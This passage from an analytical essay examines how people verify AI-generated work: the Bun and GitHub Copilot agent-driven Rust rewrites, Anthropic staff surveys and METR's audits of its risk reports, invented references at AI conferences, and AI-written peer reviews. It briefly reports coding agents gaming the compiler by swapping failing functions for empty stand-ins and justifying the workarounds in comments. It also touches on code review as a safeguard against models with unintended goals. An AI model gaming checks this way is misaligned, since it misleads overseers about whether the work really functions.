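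Even a complete record wouldn't show who read which changes. A reviewer can read a change and merge it without commenting, or discuss it with the author in a private chat. The 59 unexplained rejections show that reviewers often leave no comment, since somebody presumably looked at most of those changes before rejecting them. A written approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code either, because anyone can type "looks good" without reading it.

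Fast merging is also weak evidence that nobody read the code. Half of the merged Claude Code changes went in within about 74 minutes, but the median change added only 48 lines, which someone reading 400 lines an hour would finish in about seven minutes.

Small projects also distort average review rates. A project with one developer has nobody else to review the code, whether or not an agent wrote it. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had written almost all the code in many new projects, and that some users were extremely active. Suppose 100 teams each merge 10 agent-written changes and a colleague reviews every one, while one enthusiast merges 1,000 changes into a hobby project without review. Half of all the changes would then be unreviewed because of one person. The subset of projects with more than 100 stars reduces this problem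 but leaves out most of the projects where agents are used.

### Bun: a million new lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, catches many of those mistakes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product. The model he used wasn't yet public.

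The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. One engineer supervised the whole translation, which took 11 days in May 2026, or about 48,700 lines of Zig a day. At 400 lines an hour, reading the original once would take about 1,340 hours. Merging the translation added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read, or 63 forty-hour weeks. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take more than three hours to read.

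Engineers could in principle have read all the new code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to write it by hand, so reading it would have taken less than half as long. But at $100 an hour, the reading would have cost about $250,000, compared with $165,000 for Claude's work at list prices.

### What stood in for reading

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the agents, along with a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them over himself. This was probably the most valuable reading he did, because a mistake in the guide could have spread to every file.

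He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. One agent translated each file and two others reviewed it. The reviewing agents were also Claude, but they saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents worked on them at once, and some replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Sumner noticed long comments justifying such workarounds and told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. He generally corrected the agents' instructions like this instead of fixing the code by hand.

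The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. He had also confirmed that the tests were really running, a sensible precaution after the empty functions.

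The tests compared the new version with the old one indirectly, by checking whether it still met the suite's requirements. The reviewing agents compared the two versions' code. A more direct method is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code add-on that does this, allowing for small rounding differences.

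Sumner says he read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. Auditing the agents' reviews is a better use of one person's time than reading the first few percent of a million lines. He doesn't report what share of the code he read or how many faults he found that the agents had missed.

### The faults that got through

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. He explains four of them.

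| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust removes a certain kind of check from finished builds, and a necessary step was inside one | Live updating of web pages during development broke for some projects |
| The old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, and the new code treated it as an error | Bun crashed on such text |
| An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had up to 2,048 | The limit on stored long filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit it |
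| The new code looked for colour markers after inserting package names instead of before | A stray "r" appeared after some names |

Reading the code would have helped with some of these faults more than others. A comment marked the temporary value as a stand-in until a later phase, so anyone who read that line or searched for such comments could have caught it. But Sumner says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages and behaves differently. Comparing the two versions side by side is a poor way to find such faults unless the reader already knows where the languages differ.

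The number 19 is a minimum. Bun's release of the new version was still a preview on 8 July, although Claude Code had included it since 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, inspected his copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun inside. Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed" the switch, which is reassuring evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but weaker evidence about the rest.

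The new version should be compared with the old one, which also had many faults. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the new version fixes, though his team fixed some of them after the translation. He also says that without AI he would never have attempted a rewrite and would have kept fixing the old bugs one at a time.

The Rust compiler also can't enforce all of the language's memory rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 27,000 lines of the new code. These lines are an obvious place to focus human review. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read them in about 68 hours, although judging whether they are correct often means reading some of the surrounding code too.

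### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub used agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 of AI use, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. Stephen Toub led the work, and his teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect the software to other programs, although GitHub advertised the project as one engineer with a team of agents.

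| | Bun | Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| New code | 1,009,272 lines added | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Lines per day | About 91,800 | About 7,900 |
| Time to read it all at 400 lines an hour | About 2,520 hours | About 2,000 hours |
| Full-time readers needed to keep up | About 40 | 3 or 4 |

A few full-time reviewers could have kept pace with GitHub's rewrite, whereas Bun would have needed enough reviewers to staff a small company. GitHub's decision not to read everything therefore had more to do with whether reading it was worth the effort than with whether it was possible.

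The two projects also differed in how they introduced the new code. GitHub replaced its software piece by piece in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). This made faults easier to trace, because users could run into a fault in one piece before the team replaced the next. Even so, the 800,000 lines averaged 6,250 per pull request, or almost 16 hours of reading each. Sumner chose to replace everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts, and that code can also have faults.

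### Tests or reading?

The case for relying on tests is strongest for a translation, because the old program already defines the right answer in most cases. Tests can also run again after every change. But a person reading a million lines that are nearly all correct is in the position Bainbridge described, watching for rare faults for far longer than anyone can concentrate.

The break-even rule for checking also weighs against reading every line. If a full reading of Bun had caught all 19 known faults, it would have taken about 133 hours per fault, which is far too long to spend on a stray letter and probably too long for most of the others. A full reading would be worthwhile if the code still contains a serious fault that nobody has found, such as a security hole that exposes users' data. Reading only the riskiest parts is a reasonable compromise.

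The main objection is that tests, unlike machine-checked proofs, cover only the behaviour that someone thought to specify. For example, Bun's suite evidently had no test that stored 270,273 long filenames. Developers also often add a test after fixing a bug, so old tests tend to reflect the old program's weaknesses, while a translation fails in new places.

Bun's developers have since reduced this problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether anything breaks. They have run 100 billion of these tests on the parts of Bun that interpret code and data files, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing can find inputs that nobody thought of, but it mostly detects crashes and similar failures, so it would be unlikely to reveal that a program had produced a wrong answer without crashing.

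Many projects don't have tests good enough for this approach. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, points out that in an old code base, some of the behaviour other teams depend on isn't recorded in the code or its tests. The online shop's custom of counting the total after discounts is an example. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to think a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. It was criticising a Microsoft job advert whose goal was one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. The Bun rewrite beat that pace, but it had an unusually thorough test suite and Bun's creator in charge, so it doesn't show that a bank could do the same with 30-year-old software.

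Agents can write the missing tests, and tests made up 65.7% of the lines the .NET team's agent added. But the team warns that such tests can lock in incorrect behaviour. Bun mostly avoided this problem because its test suite existed before the translation. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted to make the suite pass.

A team can measure how often its tests catch bugs by damaging the code on purpose and counting how often a test fails. The add-on that Turner describes does this too. When an agent changed Bun's 2,048 to 64, the tests still passed. A tool that changed numbers at random might well have made the same change, and the team would then have learned about the gap before its users did. But this method can't reveal a missing requirement like the shop's discount rule, because there is no code to damage.

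## How staff at AI companies use and check their own models

Insiders are practitioners who work at companies that develop AI models. They often get new models before the public does, as Sumner did for the Bun rewrite, and use those models to build the next ones. Most evidence on how they check AI output comes from their employers, as staff surveys or internal figures that outsiders can't reproduce. Anthropic has published a good deal of both, and in 2026 it let METR examine some of its internal data.

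### Using Claude for most work, handing over little

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. It also interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it.

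Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, offered five answers, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The lowest range includes zero, so a person who could hand over nothing had to choose the same answer as a person who could hand over a fifth of her work. If the second person used Claude in 60% of her work, that fifth would be a third of everything she did with Claude.

The 59% is also approximate, because respondents chose from the same five ranges. Anthropic presumably averaged the midpoints of the ranges they chose. If so, the average of their actual estimates could be anywhere from 49% to 69%.

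The question was about what people *could* fully delegate, which may differ from what they did delegate, and it didn't define "fully delegate". Anthropic notes that some respondents may have meant work that needs no checking and others work that needs only a light check. None of the 24 questions covered how people check Claude's output or how often they find a fault, so the evidence that staff supervise Claude closely comes from their written explanations and the interviews.

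Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts on internal message channels, and 64 answered direct messages that Anthropic sent to 207 people. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so the survey wasn't anonymous. Employees may have praised Claude because their company sells it. But few engineers would want to tell their employer, under their own name, that they hand most of their work to Claude without checking it, so respondents may have understated how much they delegate.

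### What staff choose to delegate

Interviewees tended to delegate work that was easy to check. One praised Claude for tasks where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also gave it self-contained pieces of a project and code whose quality mattered little, such as throwaway debugging scripts. These choices largely fit the break-even rule for checking, because the first kind of work takes little effort to check and faults in the last kind do little harm.

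Anthropic's staff kept design decisions for themselves, as well as work that required knowledge Claude didn't have. One engineer knew so much about how the team's code worked that explaining it to Claude would have taken longer than doing the job. The online shop's rule about discounts is the same kind of knowledge. Anthropic suggests that being selective about what to give Claude may explain why its staff reported gains from AI while the developers in METR's 2025 trial were slower with it. That is possible, but METR's developers could also choose when to use AI.

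Staff also delegated work that bored them. They estimated that 44% of what they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. They may not check this work carefully, because someone who didn't want to write the code probably doesn't want to read it either, and dull tasks can still contain serious faults.

Staff disagreed about using Claude for unfamiliar work. Some used it mainly for tasks outside their own field that seemed simple, while others used it only where they could judge the result. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Someone without the engineer's experience might have accepted it, and might also have misjudged which tasks were simple.

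Many interviewees had given Claude harder work as they came to trust it. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps at first for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute, trusting it to have considered the alternatives. In both cases, trust can grow without much evidence that it should, because a driver who takes a slightly worse route rarely finds out, and a developer who accepts a hidden fault may not find out for months.

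### Losing the skill to supervise

Some staff worried that delegating work to Claude would weaken the skills they needed to check it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Bainbridge had described the same problem in automated plants. One interviewee was more worried about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it.

The interviews suggest how this could happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand learns how the system works by reading documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the bug. When Claude finds the bug directly, the engineer skips that reading. One interviewee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it, and can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

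Others were less concerned. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but expected the skills to return if they were ever needed. Another saw no point in staying in practice because they thought coding would never go back to the way it was. Some engineers solve a few problems without Claude to maintain their skills. Nobody tested either group's skills, so the study shows only that some staff were worried.

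Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this worry in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 mostly junior developers learn a Python library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

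People in the AI group who asked for explanations or worked through the concepts themselves tended to score better than those who let the assistant write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway, so this doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can stop a skill from forming. It provides little evidence about whether people lose a skill they already have, since it covered a single session with a library nobody knew at the start. It also tested debugging with a quiz, and people might do better or worse when supervising a real agent. The result does support the view of a senior engineer at Anthropic, who felt safe relying on Claude after learning to program "the hard way" but thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to keep improving. If that is right,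 companies could keep checking AI code well for years with their current staff, and not notice that newer engineers lack the skill until those people leave.

### Fewer interventions

Since the survey, staff have stepped in less often during Claude's work. The first, third and fourth rows of the table come from the staff study, and the second from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

| Average for internal Claude Code use | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
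|---|---|---|---|
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 | – |
| Human interventions per session | – | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Most actions in a row without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 | – |
| Difficulty of the task (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 | – |

The two studies give different figures for August 2025, 4.1 and 5.4, so they must have counted different things, and we can't combine them into a single fall from 6.2 to 3.3. But each shows a fall of at least a third within about half a year, and in the first study the tasks became harder over the same period.

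Staff would intervene less if Claude made fewer mistakes, and its success rate on their hardest tasks did double between August and December 2025. But they would also intervene less if they had stopped paying attention. The success rate can't fully rule this out, because Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses a similar measure, counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. If neither the user nor the judging model catches a fault, the session counts as a success, so less careful users could produce both fewer interventions and a higher success rate.

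Staff inattention is unlikely to explain most of the change. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and the models improved a great deal on outside tests over the same period. These figures are decent evidence that Claude needed less help, but much weaker evidence that staff still caught its mistakes. Counting the faults that surfaced after each session would provide better evidence of that.

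### Who writes the code and who reviews it

Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

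More code does take longer to review, though. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, a colleague reading 400 lines an hour needed 15 minutes to review them. Eight times as much code would take two hours, so every engineer would have to spend a quarter of the working day reviewing a colleague's changes.

Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review code more than they type it. It has added an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before the changes can be merged. To test the reviewer, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them.

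Catching a third is a good result for bugs that had already got past the checks in place at the time, though the new reviewer would have missed the rest. The figure also holds only if engineers would have acted on the warnings, which depends on how many false alarms came with them. Anthropic credits the original code to its engineers, whereas Claude now writes most of the code it reviews. Claude may be worse at spotting its own mistakes than other people's, as with agents that write tests for their own code, so it could catch fewer than a third of the bugs in new code.

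Staff don't all agree that Claude's code is as good as human-written code. *When AI builds itself* says many of them believe it was worse in late 2025 and is roughly as good now. A highlighted line in the same article leaves out "many believe" and states this as a fact.

Reviews also serve as a safeguard against the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers what would happen if a model pursued goals its developers hadn't intended. It lists pull request reviews among its "blocking interventions", alongside restricted environments and classifiers for the agents that staff use. To the extent that Claude does the reviewing, this safeguard depends on the same family of models it is meant to restrain. A human reviewer would add a more independent check, but would need time to read the change.

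Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring whole sequences of agents' work. This may well be a better use of those twenty hours than reading everything, but staff then have to choose which output to leave unread.

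Google has made a similar claim. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. If engineers were still writing as much by hand as before, the total amount of new code would have doubled, and so would the amount to approve. The percentages would also fit if the total hadn't changed and engineers were writing half as much by hand.

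The statement that engineers approve the code describes a rule. Like a written approval on GitHub, it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the changes. Google's figure covers all new code, while Anthropic's covers merged code, so the gap between 75% and 80% is weak evidence of which company relies on AI more.

*Harness engineering* (2026), an article by an OpenAI engineer, describes how a small team there built an internal product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and the team gradually moved almost all of the reviewing to agents. This was one new product, built around agents from the start, so OpenAI may not treat the rest of its code the same way.

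In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This claim concerns who directs the work and doesn't establish who checks the results. In the August 2025 survey, high-level planning was among the tasks staff mostly kept for themselves.

### What outsiders found when they looked

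METR has examined Anthropic's evidence three times in 2026, and each time it found problems with how Anthropic had presented the evidence or limits on what it could publish. It first reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR, the argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees.

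In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which is 6% of a sample of 16. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, about one in six employees across the company could still have disagreed. METR accepted the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

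The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

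The public statement was therefore close to what Anthropic believed, but it left out how near the figure was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its third and largest examination in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted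 access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and the result depends on the method of analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
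|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That comparison is slightly inaccurate, because the faster period began in October 2025, and METR's estimate doesn't cover work without clear answers.

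METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This is the best outside evidence that insiders rely on their own models, since AI can speed up research only if researchers act on its output. It isn't evidence that they check the output well, because a team could double its pace either by checking better with AI's help or by checking less.

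The estimate can also be compared with what staff say about their own output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Model development also depends on computing power and on which experiments people choose to run, so a team could produce four times as much and still improve its models only twice as fast. The gap between the poll and the estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that respondents exaggerated by a factor of two.

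Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions from the public version, including most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would interpret it as METR did.

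Anthropic had predicted that human review would become the bottleneck once Claude could write code faster than people could read it. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Reviewers may be keeping up, perhaps with better tools, or models may be doing so much of the reviewing that people no longer slow the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't tell which explanation is right.

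## How researchers check AI help: references, peer reviews and proofs

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence on how AI companies check their own work, but academic researchers publish their papers. Some conferences publish the peer reviews too, so anyone can look for mistakes the authors missed. Checking that a cited paper exists takes about a minute, while checking a hard calculation can take an expert a day.

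### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of this kind were badly wrong.

About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving to later stages, such as testing. A scientist who leaves an idea untested and unpublished isn't relying on it, so a longer backlog isn't a sign of careless checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders. Google sells AI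 tools, and reporting a shortage of people to test AI's ideas makes those tools look good, though the shortage may well be real.

*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites another survey, from 2025, which found that 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024. Only 27% thought they had enough training in the tools, and only 22% of the US respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

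The most direct evidence on checking habits concerns references. Tay, who heads data services at a university library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copy and paste entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format, without checking them. Researchers were copying these entries from online databases long before chatbots could write them. That was fairly safe, because a database entry may contain a wrong page number but nearly always describes a real paper. A language model can produce an entry in the same format for a paper that doesn't exist.

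### Invented references at NeurIPS

In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main places AI researchers publish, and confirmed 100 invented references. Its report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues), gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. The higher figure is 1.1% of the papers scanned.

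GPTZero's software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged those it couldn't find or could only partly match. An employee then checked every flag. The company counted references that had made-up authors or titles, or that blended several real papers into one. It excluded spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person might plausibly make.

Readers could spot some of the confirmed cases without software. One reference listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several had identification numbers ending in "XXXX". One paper accounted for 13 of the 100 cases. Each paper's authors and at least three reviewers had missed these references, even though NeurIPS had told its reviewers that year to flag invented ones.

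The NeurIPS board replied that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. This fits at least one case. After GPTZero published its list, one team said its reference had come out wrong and supplied the intended one, a real paper with the same first author and a title that began similarly. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that only about half of the affected papers seemed to be largely AI-written, so in the other half AI may have done little more than format the references.

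Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, mocked the board's reply and asked whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. The answer depends partly on what the reference was for. A garbled entry for a paper the author has read is a clerical error, but an invented paper cited as evidence leaves a claim unsupported. GPTZero's list doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

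GPTZero sells the software it used, and its report ends by recommending that software to authors, reviewers and conference organisers. ICLR, another large AI conference, hired the company after it found 50 invented references in papers under review there. GPTZero therefore has a commercial interest in finding many cases, but it published each reference with the reason for rejecting it, so readers can check the list.

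### How many are there really?

An independent audit suggests that GPTZero's 1.1% may be far too low. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimated that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least *two* likely invented references. It counted both works that don't exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists. GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references but listed only 100 that it had confirmed, so its figure is a minimum.

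Automated checkers also raise false alarms, and even a low rate can affect many papers. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.7% of references at random, about 5% of papers with 50 references would have two or more flags even if nobody had invented anything. Russinovich and colleagues reduced such errors by running a second web search for unresolved references. They also found increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, which a constant rate of false alarms wouldn't produce. Still, some of the one in twenty papers they flagged may be false alarms.

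The risk is greater with cruder tools. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an automated check couldn't verify 939 of 5,514 references from survey papers about AI. For 78.5% of the 939, the cause was badly extracted text, and for 16.4% it was a broken link. Only 5.1%, or about 48 references, had no plausible match. Counting all 939 as invented would have put the rate of invented references at 17%, when it was below 1%.

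### Why a one-minute check is revealing

Most of what a scientific paper says takes expertise to judge, but anyone with a web browser can usually check whether a reference leads to a real work by the stated authors. If a published paper contains an invented reference, almost certainly nobody looked it up. Several people may have checked a proof carefully, however, and still missed a subtle mistake.

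Checking references is also clearly worth the time under the break-even rule. Suppose one reference in 200 is invented and a minute's search always exposes it. Checking saves time on average if an invented reference would set the author back more than 200 minutes, and a rejected paper sets the author back months. But if nobody is likely to notice the invented reference, the author has little to lose by skipping the check, and readers waste time looking for a paper that doesn't exist. This was probably the usual situation before conferences began scanning references.

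Counts of invented references are a limited measure of how well authors check their work. An author who didn't look up a reference may have checked the experiments carefully, and a paper whose references all exist may still cite works that its authors never read or that don't support the claim. The counts also can't be used to calculate how often invented references are caught, because nobody knows how many of them authors deleted before submitting, or how many papers reviewers rejected because of them.

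### What conferences did in 2026

Organisers of several 2026 conferences looked for invented references themselves. ICLR, which received 19,525 submissions in a valid format, ran a checker on them. The checker wrongly flagged many real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, checked the flagged references, then the program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people saw each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to have an invented reference, subject to appeal. It rejected 779 submissions for breaking rules of all kinds, but didn't say how many of these had invented references.

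Reviewers for ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had already caught many non-existent references when a final check of accepted papers found others in more than 100 papers. Organisers confirmed these by hand and withdrew the acceptances, although some authors had probably booked their travel. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process. The organisers said it made no difference whether a person or a model had made up the reference.

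| Papers | How many had invented references |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers (GPTZero) | 1.1%, as a minimum |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025, accepted papers | About 5% had two or more likely cases |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers |
| ACL 2026, accepted papers | More than 100 papers |
| SIGCSE TS 2026, on computing education | 2.3% |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.4% (one in 277) |

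The third row comes from *HalluCitation Matters*, by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe. Half of the affected papers they found were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they studied. The SIGCSE figure comes from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which confirmed its cases by hand and found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors. The biomedical figure comes from *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which cites a study in The Lancet that found one affected paper in 2,828 in 2023. The biomedical rate has risen tenfold in about two years.

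AI and computing conferences have higher rates of invented references than biomedicine, even though their authors should be especially aware that language models make them up. The audits used different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. AI researchers probably also use the tools more, which would produce more invented references even if they checked each one as carefully as a doctor would. But knowing about the problem evidently didn't lead all of them to take the minute needed to check a reference, just as training doesn't prevent automation bias.

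Software makes a first check of references cheap. Russinovich and colleagues released their checker for free and put the cost of one scan at about $0.04 per paper, which would be roughly $860 for all 21,575 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS 2025. The main burden is the time people spend on false alarms, which authors could resolve fastest because they know which paper they meant to cite.

For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) as very likely in breach, mainly on the evidence of a commercial detector called Pangram, and asked for proof that another 123 complied. The chairs accepted that an author might use AI and personally verify every line, but they objected that readers can't tell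 whether the author did, so the work of verifying passes to the reviewers.

To win an appeal, authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the AI's edits, with evidence that people had checked the result. These records are better evidence of verification than a signed declaration. The detector can only estimate who wrote the text, so it can't show whether the author checked it. The chairs also used only ten samples to test the effect of different kinds of AI use.

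### Peer reviews written by AI

Some peer reviewers have left the job of checking other people's work to a model. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. If the entirely AI-generated reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of getting at least one.

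Pangram sells the detector, but it ran a sensible control on ICLR reviews from 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT existed. The detector classed none of the human-written reviews as entirely AI-generated, so the 21% probably isn't mostly false positives. The distinction between heavy editing and full generation is less clear. If a reviewer read the paper closely, made notes and had a model write them up, the review might be classed as either.

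Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and argued that reviewers were letting the model judge the paper as well as write the review. This is plausible because models tend to flatter. But busy or lenient reviewers may also be more likely to use AI, and they might have given generous scores without it.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It ran two detectors on every review, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and left them to judge the quality. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, points out that judging an AI review's quality takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Area chairs who can't put in that effort for each paper have no quick test comparable to looking up a reference.

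ICML, the third of these large AI conferences, used a trap instead. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred B had to follow A. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers then caught people who broke Policy A:

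1. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
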